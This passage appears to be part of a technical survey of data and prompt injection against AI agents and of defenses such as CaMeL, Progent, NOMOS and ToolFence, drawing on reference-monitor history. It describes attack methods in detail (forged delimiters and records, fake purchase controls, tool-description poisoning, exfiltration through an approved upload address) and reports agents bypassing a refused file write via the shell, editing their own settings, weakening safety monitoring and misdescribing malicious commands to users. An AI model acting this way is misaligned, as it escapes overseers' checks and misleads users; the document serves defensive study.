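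Forged delimiters did not have to be exact to work. Against GPT-5.2, several kinds that a JSON parser would reject succeeded 36 to 43% of the time. Accuracy mattered more on web pages, where exact copies always worked on GPT-5.2 and inexact ones worked 20 to 53% of the time. Attackers can use exact copies there because real web agents do not escape these delimiters. In JSON, a complete fake record succeeded 31 to 43% of the time, depending on the model, compared with only 12 to 20% for stray fake fields.

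### Defended agents

To test whole agents, Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to AgentDojo, for use with 96 of its user tasks. For comparison, they also ran 935 of the benchmark's existing instruction injections. The agent ran on GPT-5.2.

| Defense | What it does | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
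| AlignmentCheck | Uses a model to judge whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then gives the steps to separate executors | 40.7% |
| Randomized field names | Adds unpredictable characters to the names of fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Separates the planner from the model that reads untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks labels and enforces policies | 23.1% |
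| Progent | Checks each call against privilege rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks implicit flows | 0.0% |

The instruction injections succeeded in 0.0 to 0.7% of cases across the same set of agents, and in 0.2% with no added defense. GPT-5.2's training was evidently enough for it to resist them.

This contrast is real but somewhat less stark than it looks from the numbers. The instruction injections are a fixed set that was public long before GPT-5.2, so the near-zero rate is little evidence of how adaptive ones would perform. The two kinds of success can also differ in seriousness. Choi and colleagues count a data injection as successful if the attacker's value appears in the final answer, so some successes are false reports to the user rather than harmful actions. On the other hand, all 108 data injections follow one pattern, and Choi and colleagues report no tuning against individual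 defenses, so a determined attacker might do better.

Prompt Guard flagged none of the 108 data injections because they contain nothing that looks like an order, though it also missed most of the instruction injections, catching only 35%. AlignmentCheck looks for actions that depart from the user's request, but the actions in these attacks matched it. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred 14 to a human. In 13 of those 14, it gave an unrelated reason, which could mislead the reviewer.

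A fixed plan gave IsolateGPT little protection, since the plan still used whatever value the executor returned. CaMeL without a policy has the same weakness, because its quarantined model can extract the wrong value from the email. Progent stopped the attacks in which its rules happened to restrict the argument the attacker had corrupted.

### The dropped label

CaMeL's normal mode should have done much better than the version with no policy, because forged data keeps its untrusted label and the policy can block it. But the two rates correspond to 25 and 27 successes out of 108. Choi and colleagues traced this to an implementation bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, the software did not copy the result's label to the new value, so untrusted data lost its label and passed the policy check. They reported the bug to CaMeL's designers.

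In these cases, the attack got through even though the original label and the policy could both have been correct. The code that carries labels between values is part of the trusted base, so a mistake there voids the guarantee even if the argument for the design is sound. AgentDojo's usual attacks were unlikely to expose the bug, because the fixed plan blocks most of them before labels matter.

CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% with no defense. Choi and colleagues take the absence of successful attacks as evidence that correct label tracking with precise policies can prevent data injection. They had also extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer, which may have contributed to the drop in completed tasks. They report no run of the normal mode with the bug repaired, so it is unclear whether a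 configuration that completes more tasks could also have stopped every attack.

### Deployed products and their vendors

Choi and colleagues demonstrated attacks on three web agents: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. The user asks the agent to summarize the reviews on a shopping page, and one review imitates an entry in the agent's own summary of that page. The forged entry looks like a "read more" control but carries the purchase button's identifier. The agent clicks it and buys the product.

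Three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI, had two further weaknesses. When a developer asked for the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended, the agent could mistake a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and run the stranger's command. A contributor could also forge the record of a code review, and the agent would then merge code it had never examined. ChatGPT and Claude both named the wrong sender when connected to email.

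Asking the user for approval did not solve the problem. The coding agents requested permission before running a command, but they based their explanation on the same misreading, so they could present a malicious command as the maintainer's suggestion. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click but did not name the element.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the study appeared in July 2026. FPT IS's *Agent Data Injection*, a security briefing that draws on The Hacker News, dates the reports to January 2026. It adds that the click attack still worked in July on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then the newest models available to the researchers. With Opus 4.8, the agent recognized the attack only after it had placed the order. Choi said in mid-July that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned",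 though vendors may have changed their products since. According to the briefing, there were no known attacks outside research.

Vendors can know about a class of attack long before they fix it. Willison (2025), a developer, noted in November that Google already listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity as "known issues". Google was working on them, but researchers could not claim rewards for reporting them.

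Ordinary code can accept forged signals too. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, runs certain built-in tasks when the user clicks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found that any other extension could fake the click and make the agent read the user's email, because Claude in Chrome never checked that the click was real. A developer can fix this with an ordinary check, since browsers mark which clicks come from a person, but a model has no equally reliable way to tell which part of its context is a genuine record.

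### False values in genuine fields

An attacker can also plant a false value without imitating any structure. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who writes only in fields they legitimately control and can't alter metadata the system assigns. The paper's software turns existing tests of agents' usefulness into security tests. It finds places where an outsider could write, chooses a harmful goal, and has a language model refine the planted text for up to 12 rounds.

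Some of the resulting texts give no order and instead present a value as a correction to an outdated record, a saved preference or a platform requirement. In one test, a customer asks an agent to have lunch delivered to their workplace, and the merchant's product name includes a false notice that the workplace has moved. The agent sends the lunch to the attacker's address, even after the simulated customer questions it. The attack works without disguising the field's origin, because the agent wrongly accepts a merchant's claim about the customer.

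Wang and colleagues use an owner-authority rule to decide what counts as an attack. If the user's task depends on someone's data, a false or unwelcome value from that person is an attack only when it goes beyond what the person may decide. For example, a company may set the amount on a bill it issues, so a higher amount in the bill is not an injection, but a stranger's unrelated email that causes the same change is an injection.

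The main tests used DeepSeek-V4 Flash as the agent in three settings: personal assistance, customer service and command-line work. With no defense, the attacks succeeded in 50.0%, 45.9% and 44.4% of cases. PromptArmor, which looks for injections and deletes them, reduced these rates only to 35.4%, 43.5% and 35.6%. Repeating the user's request around each tool result lowered them further, to 20.8%, 24.7% and 22.2%. These figures also include attacks that ask for an extra action, so they don't measure forged values alone. In the personal-assistance setting, though, attacks that changed an action the agent was already going to take succeeded more often than attacks that added a new one.

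DRIFT shows how a check on arguments can miss a forged value. It lists the arguments it expects before the agent reads any data, then compares each call with that list. When a value only becomes known during the task, such as a recipient named in a file or the payee on a bill, the list has no entry for it and the check skips it. Attacks succeeded against DRIFT in 22.9% of personal-assistance cases and 18.8% of customer-service cases.

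No attacks succeeded against CaMeL in the two settings where it could run, but this is weak evidence. It ran without a security policy, as it did when 25.0% of Choi and colleagues' attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues explain that CaMeL often took a different route through the task and never reached the planted text. It also completed only 33.7% of ordinary personal-assistance tasks and none of the command-line tasks.

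### Malicious or changed tool descriptions

Tool descriptions are a harder case because the attacker may be the person entitled to write them. A developer describes a tool in ordinary language, and the agent adds the description to the model's context when it connects to the tool. *MCP-ITP* (2026) uses the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions planted in such a description. For example, a currency converter's description could include a false rule about how to use the payment tool. Choi and colleagues assume honest tools, and FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so neither study's results cover this attack.

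*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarizes MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases built on 353 tools from 45 real servers. The 20 agent setups tested generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit, possibly because they follow descriptions more faithfully. *MCP-ITP* reports that most existing injection methods lose much of their success when their text appears in a tool's description instead of its result. A test that reuses old injections in descriptions would therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

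A tool's description can also change after the user has approved the tool, a trick called a rug pull. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), the Model Context Protocol does not pin descriptions to a version or identify them by a cryptographic hash, which would change whenever the text did. An audit therefore covers only the description the auditor saw. Voice assistants had a similar problem earlier. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills that found weak vetting and skills whose underlying software changed after approval.

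Signed tool definitions address part of this problem. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a proposal that gives each tool a cryptographic identity and each version a fixed definition, so that any change is visible. But a signature can't make a malicious description safe. The approval screen may also show less text than the model receives, in which case the signature preserves text that no person has read. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines this gap.

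Other proposals avoid relying on the developer's description. TRUSTDESC, also summarized in *Weighing the Envelope*, writes a new one from the tool's code. It instead assumes that the code is honest and available for inspection. Girrens and Wang offer an optional mode in which SPA's planner never sees the installed tools' names or descriptions. The system infers the abilities it needs from the user's request, plans with those, and then matches them to real tools. The task fails if there is no match, and these failures were the main limit on how much the agent could do in this mode.

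### What the remedies cost

Random identifiers are the simplest remedy that the tests support. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser gives page elements unpredictable identifiers, and the click attack failed against it. When Choi and colleagues used six random characters as identifiers in their web tests, the attack success rate fell to zero for all six models if the attacker didn't know the characters. If the attacker did know them, the rate was 60 to 100%. Six characters, each a letter or digit, allow 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, combinations, so guessing is impractical as long as the identifiers stay secret and change often.

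Adding random characters to the end of JSON field names reduced the attack success rate to 3.0% or less. The rate stayed that low even when the attacker knew the characters, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The models were also told to trust only fields with the right ending, which may have made them read more carefully. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 74.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 83.9% to 78.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hardly changed for the other four models.

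Whole agents kept most of their utility with random field names and completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks. But 28.7% of attacks still worked, typically by adding a false item to a list the agent processed as a whole. If the user asks for the total of all transactions, an extra transaction distorts the sum even though its field names are wrong. Random names also can't protect formats without named fields, such as Markdown.

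Stripping delimiter-like characters from untrusted text also lowers attack success, to between 0 and 3.0% in JSON and between 0 and 26.7% on web pages. But it reduces accuracy without an attack much more, to between 68 and 72% in JSON and between 67 and 81% on web pages, because links and file paths contain the same characters. Stripping only a few characters would preserve more legitimate text, but an attacker could use others, because models accept many substitutes for the real delimiters.

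Typed fields, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list, cannot hold a fake email, but a number field can hold a forged account number. These studies do not measure the drawbacks of typed fields, and the body of a message must still be free text.

Software can also check the metadata instead of leaving that to the model. The mail service's record already contains the true sender, so ordinary code could refuse to pay unless that field matched the supplier. A forged email inside the body would then have no effect on the check. Progent similarly enforces its rules outside the model. They let through fewer attacks than random field names did, at nearly the same utility (81.4%), but someone has to write a rule for every argument that matters.

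Signing bills does not help if the model selects which passage to treat as the supplier's bill, because it may select a forged one. The payment check has to take the account number directly from the record whose signature the code verified.

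## Whether the policy is right, and who may change it

A reference monitor enforces whatever policy it is given. If the payment rule allows the outsider's account, the monitor lets the theft through, and if the rule omits the supplier's account, the bill stays unpaid. The rules therefore have to be right, but nobody can write them all in advance for an agent that gets new requests all day.

### How Progent's rules work

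Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a language for such rules and a monitor that enforces them. Each rule names one tool and either allows or forbids calls to it. It can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted recipients or a text pattern. It also has a priority and a fallback, which is what happens when the monitor blocks a call. A small policy for the bill, in simplified form, could look like this:

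```
allow read_file
  when path == "bill-december-2023.txt"

allow send_money
  when recipient in [accounts the user has paid before]
   and amount <= 500
  fallback: return "Payment not allowed. Try another way."
```

When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code collects the rules for that tool and sorts them by priority, with forbid rules ahead of allow rules of equal priority. The first rule whose conditions fit the arguments decides whether the call is allowed. If none fits, the monitor blocks the call, so this agent can't read other files or send email. The fallback can end the run, ask the user or return a message to the agent. By default, Progent returns a message so the agent can try to finish the task in a permitted way.

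Because the check is deterministic, whether it makes the right decision depends on the policy's conditions. Progent includes a type checker and a solver that warns when two rules overlap, which helps policy writers avoid mistakes. Neither can verify that an account belongs to the supplier.

A rule can have the right purpose and still be too loose. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) wrote 33 working variants of harmful calls, for example by adding an extra recipient to a list or using an address that ends like a permitted one. A list of permitted tools with no argument checks admitted 27 of them. Simple argument checks admitted 18, hardened checks admitted 6, and permissions tied to the user's specific task admitted 1. Attackers who didn't vary their arguments had about the same success against the simple and the hardened checks,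 so a static benchmark would have shown little difference between the two kinds of check.

Some policies are easy to get right. Shi and colleagues protected a medical-records agent with a rule that forbids deleting the database, and no attacks succeeded, because no ordinary request needs that tool. In another test, the attacker added a malicious tool to the agent's toolset. When the developer, who knew which tools to trust, allowed only those, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to zero. An early version of the paper reports that 7.3% of attacks still succeeded when a model had to guess from the user's request which tools to permit, mostly because the malicious tools had names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate ones.

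### The payee in the bill

Paying the bill is harder because the user and the outsider need the same tool. The table shows how different rules for the recipient would work.

| Accounts the rule allows | Genuine bill, known supplier | Genuine bill, new supplier | Bill with a forged account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any account | Paid | Paid | Outsider is paid |
| Any account that appears in the bill | Paid | Paid | Outsider is paid |
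| Accounts the user has paid before | Paid | Blocked | Blocked |
| Accounts the user typed in the request | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

No rule in the table allows payment to a new supplier and also stops the forgery, because in both cases the account number is unfamiliar and comes from the file. To tell the two cases apart, the monitor needs information from another source, such as a supplier register or a person who knows the account.

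*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) proposes a more precise version of the rule in the second row. A model turns the user's request into permissions before the agent reads any outside data. Each sensitive argument must either match a value the user gave or come from a source the user named. If the user asks to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, an account number from an unrelated email fails the check, even if the tool and the amount are right. The permission also covers only one payment, so an attacker can't reuse it to repeat the payment.

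This stops attacks from anywhere except the bill. In Li and colleagues' example, the attacker's message is in a different source. As they describe the check, a value passes if it appears in the output of the named source, so an account number forged in the bill would pass. They report that no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded with the model Qwen3-max, compared with 21.2% without a defense, and that the agent completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% without one. Despite the AgentDojo result, someone still has to decide whether to trust the named source.

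Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not cover attacks that need only the permissions the user's task needs, such as tricking an agent into preferring one legitimate product over another. A forged number in the bill arguably falls under this exclusion, since the theft uses the same permission that the payment requires. A reader who knows only Progent's attack success rate would probably not expect such a theft to be excluded.

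### Why three tests of Progent disagree

For most requests, Progent has a model write a policy from the user's words and the list of tools. Three groups have tested this version on AgentDojo. In each test, the same model ran the agent and wrote the policies.

| | Progent paper | NOMOS rerun | LaunchSafe rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
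| Tasks | All four environments | Banking only | 8 tasks each from banking, Slack and workspace |
| Attack success | 39.9% to 1.0% | 46.5% to 5.6% | 25.8% to 4.2% |
| Utility | 79.4% to 76.3%, no attack | 79.2% to 62.5%, no attack | 45.2% to 27.1%, under attack |

The Progent paper also reports a result of 0%, but the source of that result differs between versions. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, attribute the second version's 0% to hand-written policies, but they could not repeat the test because the public code doesn't include those policies. In the current version, the 0% comes from a setting in which a person approves changes to the policy. Shi and colleagues assume that this person never gives the agent unrestricted access to payments and rejects any attempt to add a malicious address to the permitted recipients. When software approves every change instead, the result is 1.0%. In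 both versions, the 0% therefore depends on a person making no relevant mistakes when writing the policy or approving changes to it.

Yu and colleagues ran every pairing of banking task and attack twice, 288 runs in all, and 16 attacks succeeded against Progent. Nine were on a request to pay a bill "like last month" and three on a request to pay the bill in a named file. The other four were on refund requests where the recipient comes from the transaction history. None of these requests contains the recipient's account number, so a policy written from the request can't restrict the recipient to the right account, and the policy allows the attacker's account.

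This explains part of the difference in attack success. Many AgentDojo tasks name their recipient or don't need a risky tool, so the average attack success rate over all four environments is lower than the rate for banking alone. The early version of the Progent paper offers a closer comparison, reporting that 2.8% of banking attacks succeeded with GPT-4o, about half the rate in the NOMOS rerun.

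The model that writes the policies probably explains some of the rest. In that early version, Shi and colleagues found that letting GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise the policy during a task reduced attack success and improved utility. When four weaker models, including Llama 3.3 70B, revised the policy, attack success rose substantially and utility barely improved. Both reruns used smaller open models, but neither changed only the policy writer, so they don't show how much it mattered.

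The loss of 16.7 points of utility in the NOMOS rerun is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2 to 31.2 points, because banking has only 16 user tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to policies that are sometimes too narrow for the task they were written for. They work for a company, Corners, and ran Progent as a comparison for their own system, but they report that their system also refuses the legitimate payment in the bill-file task.

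Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, which sells security tools built on the same approach as Progent. Their June 2026 rerun is small, and its averages combine environments with very different results. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time in banking, 58.3% in Slack and never in workspace, where the weak model read the injections but kept answering the user's question. Excluding workspace, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from about 39% to about 6%. Utility under attack stayed at 31.9% in banking but fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in Slack and from 56.3% to 28.5% in workspace, even though no attacks had succeeded there without the defense.

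In all three tests, per-request rules stopped most of AgentDojo's stock attacks. How much work the agent could still do varied between the tests, so a buyer would have to measure that with their own model and tasks.

### Policies that change during a task

A fixed policy works only if the request reveals every permission the task will need. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to collect employees' hobbies from Slack and post them on the company website. One employee has shared a link to a blog, and the agent needs permission to open it, but a policy written from the request could not have listed that address.

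Updates can also make a policy stricter. For example, a user might ask the agent to send money to Apple, based on past transactions. The initial policy has to allow payments to any account because Apple's account number isn't known yet. After a trusted lookup tool returns the number, the policy can restrict payments to that account.

Both kinds of update helped in the early tests with GPT-4o. In Slack, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 61.9% to 90.5%, mostly because updates gave the agent permissions that the initial policy lacked. In banking, attack success fell from 9.7% to 2.8%, mostly because updates tightened rules that were too broad.

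The information that justifies a policy update comes from tool results, which an outsider may have written. Progent limits this danger by splitting the update into two steps. First, a model sees the request and the tool call, but not the result, and decides whether the call could justify a change. If so, a second model call uses the result to rewrite the task's rules. Text planted in the result can't affect the decision to reconsider the policy, but it can affect what the new policy allows.

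Villa and colleagues object that the defense still relies on a model to ignore malicious instructions in untrusted text. They suggest having a separate model judge each update in isolation from the agent. This would help if the separate model received only the proposed change and the user's request. In the bill example, though, it would receive an unfamiliar account number and have no way to check it.

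Shi and colleagues tested attacks aimed at the updater. In the early version, the average attack success rate rose from 2.2% to 4.0% at most, which they call a marginal increase. Again, some areas did worse than the average. A general reminder to permit more tools raised the rate in banking from 2.8% to 12.5%, and an instruction naming the tools the attacker needed raised it in travel from 5.7% to 10.0%. For the current version, they replaced two of the three attacks, one of them with an automated attack tool, AgentVigil, and had software approve every change. According to Narisetty and colleagues, attack success rates then ranged from about 0.5% to 4.2%.

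Narisetty and colleagues wrote their own attack on the updater, presenting the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorized. Overall attack success fell from 4.2% with the stock attack to 2.6%. In banking it rose from 1.9% to 3.7%, but with 72 cases per run the difference is about one case. They think the milder wording persuaded the agent less often, and that this outweighed any gain against the updater. They acknowledge that the low rate may be due to a weak attack. They did not try an optimized attack or one that uses only actions the policy already allows.

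The current version of Progent treats the two kinds of update differently. Let A be the set of calls that a policy allows. An update is a narrowing if

A_new ⊆ A_old,

so that the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. A solver can check this without reading the text that prompted the change. Narrowings go ahead, and anything else is an expansion that needs approval. Shi and colleagues report that 6% of updates need it.

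The solver check is an improvement because planted text can't make it classify an expansion as a narrowing. But a narrowing isn't always safe. Suppose the initial policy allows payments to any account because the user's request named none. The agent reads the forged bill, and the updater restricts payments to the account in it. The solver classifies this change as a narrowing, so nobody has to approve it, and the agent can now pay only the outsider's account. If the initial policy allowed no payments until someone approved an account, the same update would be an expansion and would need approval, but the user would see more approval requests.

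Shi and colleagues also prevent the updater from changing some rules. Developers can write generic rules that apply to every task, and the model may revise only the rules it wrote for the current one. A generic limit of $500 per payment would stay in place however many persuasive bills the model read, but it would also block payment of a genuine $600 bill.

### Policies for a purpose and policies from a document

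Another way to protect the policy writer is to keep untrusted text away from it. When the user makes a request, Conseca, which Villa and colleagues analyze, writes a policy for that request using only trusted context. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy. An outsider's text can't loosen the policy because the policy writer never reads that text.

But the agent's planner does read it. Villa and colleagues point out that a manipulated planner could choose actions that each look harmless but together serve the attacker. Conseca would miss this because it checks actions one at a time. For example, the policy might permit reading a private document and emailing a colleague, although the user never meant the document to go into the email. ControlValve, another system they discuss, addresses this by having a model write out the permitted sequences of calls before the task starts.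 If the model permits too many sequences, the attack remains possible for the whole task.

If the agent needs a permission that its initial set lacks, ToolFence has an isolated model review the proposed call with its exact arguments and decide whether to grant the permission. This lets the agent continue when the first plan left out a necessary step, but an attacker can try to persuade the reviewer. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of attacks in the AgentLAB benchmark succeeded against ToolFence, compared with 76.3% with no defense. In AgentLAB, the attacker builds up a plausible story over several legitimate steps. Li and colleagues' main results don't separate mistaken grants from other failures, so it's unclear how many of the successful attacks persuaded the reviewer.

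NOMOS instead starts from the written rules that an organization already has for its staff or agents. A compiler turns a document into rules once, before deployment. It splits the text into clauses, and a model translates each clause into candidate rules using a fixed list of conditions. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the candidates that a majority of runs produced. Ordinary code then checks these candidates against the definitions of the available tools and repairs or rejects those that can't work. The monitor makes no model calls during a task.

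Yu and colleagues measured how often the translation goes wrong for two policy documents from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. In the retail case, the instruction to authenticate customers before doing anything else became a rule that blocked every tool for unauthenticated customers. The blocked tools included the two that look customers up, so nobody could have been authenticated. The code detected the circularity and exempted those two tools.

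Structural checks can't find a rule that works as written but means the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues therefore replay each rule against records of an unprotected agent and look for rules that would have blocked successful work. In a telecoms example, the document required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate. It would have refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests. Replay doesn't reveal rules that block too little, because they don't interfere with the recorded work.

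With the compiled rules, the share of consequential calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tests. The tests involved no attacker, so they show that the rules also correct an agent's own mistakes.

The banking rules allow payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. By AgentDojo's count, no attacks succeeded in 288 runs. In 8 of those runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone already in the history. The policy allows such payments, and they wouldn't enrich the outsider. The rule also assumes that accounts in the history are safe to pay. If the history includes incoming transfers, an outsider might get onto the list of allowed accounts by sending the user a small sum.

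In the Slack environment, the results depended heavily on a single rule. The compiled rule looked for an argument called "recipient", which the tool it was meant to guard doesn't have. The rule never took effect, and 15 of 105 attacks led to a harmful call. The compiler's later check replaced it with a broader rule that examines whatever target the tool uses. No attacks got through after that, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many Slack tasks require the agent to act on people or links that it finds by reading, and the broader rule refuses those actions too. This is the same dilemma as with the bill, and fixing an obvious bug made it visible.

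Each method lacks some of the information it needs. A policy generated from a request reflects what the user wants now, but the model has to guess at anything the user didn't mention. A compiled policy applies the organization's rules consistently, whoever makes the request, but it can't make an exception when a customer has a good reason for an unusual request. The two can be combined, with compiled rules as a fixed outer limit and generated rules inside it. If the payee appears only in the bill, the combined system would still have to either trust the bill or refuse it.

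### The user as the final check

When the rules can't decide, most designs ask the user. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL does this for tasks that depend on untrusted content, and Progent asks when an update would expand the policy. The security claim then depends on how users answer.

The papers mostly assume how users will answer requests for approval. Shi and colleagues simulate one user who recognizes every malicious expansion and another who approves everything. These are useful limits, and their results on AgentDojo differ by only one percentage point because few of the benchmark's attacks reach a request for approval. The user's answer would matter more on tasks like the bill, where the rules leave more to the user.

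Aljumaily and colleagues model a reviewer between these extremes. Their reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

where L is the average number of approval requests in an ordinary task and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the requests already made in the same run. The middle term represents fatigue and the last represents being worn down by repeated requests. With L = 0.57, the figure for one of their designs, the reviewer catches about 75% of harmful requests at first. After ten earlier attempts, that falls to about 36%.

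In every simulation run with no monitor in front of the reviewer, an agent under the attacker's control kept asking until the reviewer approved a severe action. With both the reviewer's fatigue and the wearing-down effect removed, severe actions still occurred in 92.6% of runs. As with repeated injection attempts, small chances add up. A reviewer who consistently catches 90% of harmful requests still has about a 93% chance of approving at least one of 25.

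A reviewer behind a strict monitor did better. The monitor alone blocked all the severe actions but let some less serious ones through, so attacks succeeded in 23.1% of runs. Asking the reviewer about any consequential action the agent proposed after reading untrusted data reduced this to 8.7%. Aljumaily and colleagues also suggest an approval budget, under which software refuses all further requests once a run has produced a set number, so that an attacker cannot succeed by persistence.

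These figures follow from assumptions about the reviewer, and Aljumaily and colleagues say they did not measure people. The argument about repeated attempts holds for any reviewer who sometimes errs, but the size of the effect depends on the assumed error rates.

There is little published evidence on how people answer permission prompts in practice. Li and colleagues write that users accept "the vast majority" of them, but give no figure. An approval rate would also be hard to interpret by itself. If 99 of 100 requests are legitimate, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, and so does a careless one who refuses one request in 100 at random. A useful study would mix known harmful requests into people's normal work and count how many they refuse. It would also have to run for weeks to capture habituation, the tendency to stop paying attention to a warning that has always been harmless. The evaluations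 of Progent, NOMOS and ToolFence include no such study.

Reducing the number of prompts should slow habituation, so Progent's 6% is encouraging. But the remaining requests are the hard cases, and a user who has seen the agent handle everything else correctly may have little reason to suspect the one change it asks about.

Even an attentive user can judge only what the screen shows. Shi and colleagues assume that a careful user rejects malicious addresses, which requires recognizing them, but a forged account number looks like any other. The agent's explanation may not help, since Choi and colleagues found coding agents that, in their approval requests, described an attacker's command as a maintainer's advice.

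Approvals also differ in scope. In NOMOS, a confirmation covers one attempt at an action, so the agent has to ask again if the attempt fails. In Progent, approving an expansion allows every later call in the task that fits the new rule. A user who thinks they are approving one payment could therefore be approving several, unless the rule or the payment tool limits the number.

For the bill, ordinary code could show the user the account number exactly as the payment tool will receive it, the name of the file it came from and a warning that the user has never paid that account. None of this proves the account belongs to the supplier. The user can check by calling the supplier on a number they already have, because the outsider who altered the bill doesn't control that call.

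## Whether every action is really checked

A correct payment rule protects the user only if every payment is checked against it. If the agent can also pay by running a script that contacts the bank directly, the rule won't stop those payments. Operating-system designers faced the same problem in the 1970s, and researchers now apply those designers' standard to agents.

### Anderson's three conditions

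The standard comes from a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run any program. The report's answer was a reference monitor that compares every attempt to use a file, device or program with a list of what the user may do. The monitor has to meet three conditions:

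- *Always invoked.* No access avoids the check. A program that is exempt from it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two conditions itself.
- *Tamper-proof.* The programs under the monitor's control can't change it.
- *Small enough to verify.* People can analyze and test all of it, so they know that it works and that nothing gets around it.

Anderson applied these conditions to a commercial operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but for input and output the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too large to verify, and several teams of testers had already broken into it.

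A language model is even harder to verify, so a defense that relies on the model to refuse can't meet the third condition. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ring-0 by Default* that rules written in a system prompt fail all three conditions. A check outside the model can be unavoidable and tamper-proof, but only on the routes it covers.

One test used three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command could write to the same place. In all five runs with a real model, the model used the shell to write the file, in four of them after the file tool had refused. There was no attacker in this test, and the model found another way to finish the task. Network access had a similar gap. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini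 CLI check which host they contact, but shell commands in all three products reached an internal host.

Users who choose the most permissive mode give up most checks, so these results are weaker evidence about the default settings. By default, Codex CLI confines the whole process with an operating-system sandbox, and Claude Code asks for approval. Still, blocking an action in one tool evidently doesn't guarantee the agent can't perform it.

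In the same tests, each agent in the permissive mode could edit its own settings file, which raises the possibility of tampering, but Li, Huang and colleagues did not show that the product then adopted the change. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

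Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a second model as a reviewer to approve actions. When Li, Huang and colleagues cut off or garbled the reviewer's replies, both products blocked the action, which is the safe outcome. But the reviewer reads the text of the action, which the agent wrote, and in Codex CLI it also reads tool output and the agent's justification. Text that misleads the agent may therefore reach the reviewer too. Li, Huang and colleagues did not try to fool either product's reviewer, so their experiments don't show how often that would work.

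### The confused deputy

A monitor can check every action and still allow one that serves the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission, and let it overwrite the billing records.

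The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it couldn't specify which one it was using. It is an example of a confused deputy, a component with authority that someone else can lead it to misuse. Hardy considers making the compiler reject certain file names, but someone would have to add every new sensitive file to the list, and some users may have good reasons to write in that directory.

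Hardy's solution is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user would have to hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and no ordinary user would have one for the billing records. (CaMeL uses the same word for its tags on data, which are something different.)

Agents are prone to this problem because they use their user's authority while acting on text from strangers. When the assistant pays a forged bill, the bank receives a valid request from an authorized agent. Handing the bill to a helper agent may not reduce the danger. In all 45 runs by Li, Huang and colleagues, a helper could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent agent could.

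### An approved destination for unapproved contents

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied a confused deputy made of several defenses. A guard examines each tool call the model proposes. A sandbox runs the permitted calls with no network access and keeps protected files read-only. Some tasks require the agent to upload a report, so a service on the host, outside the sandbox, forwards requests the guard has approved.

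The guard allows uploads to one address. In the central attack, planted text tells the agent to include a secret from a settings file in an upload to that address. The agent is allowed to read the file because ordinary work may require it.

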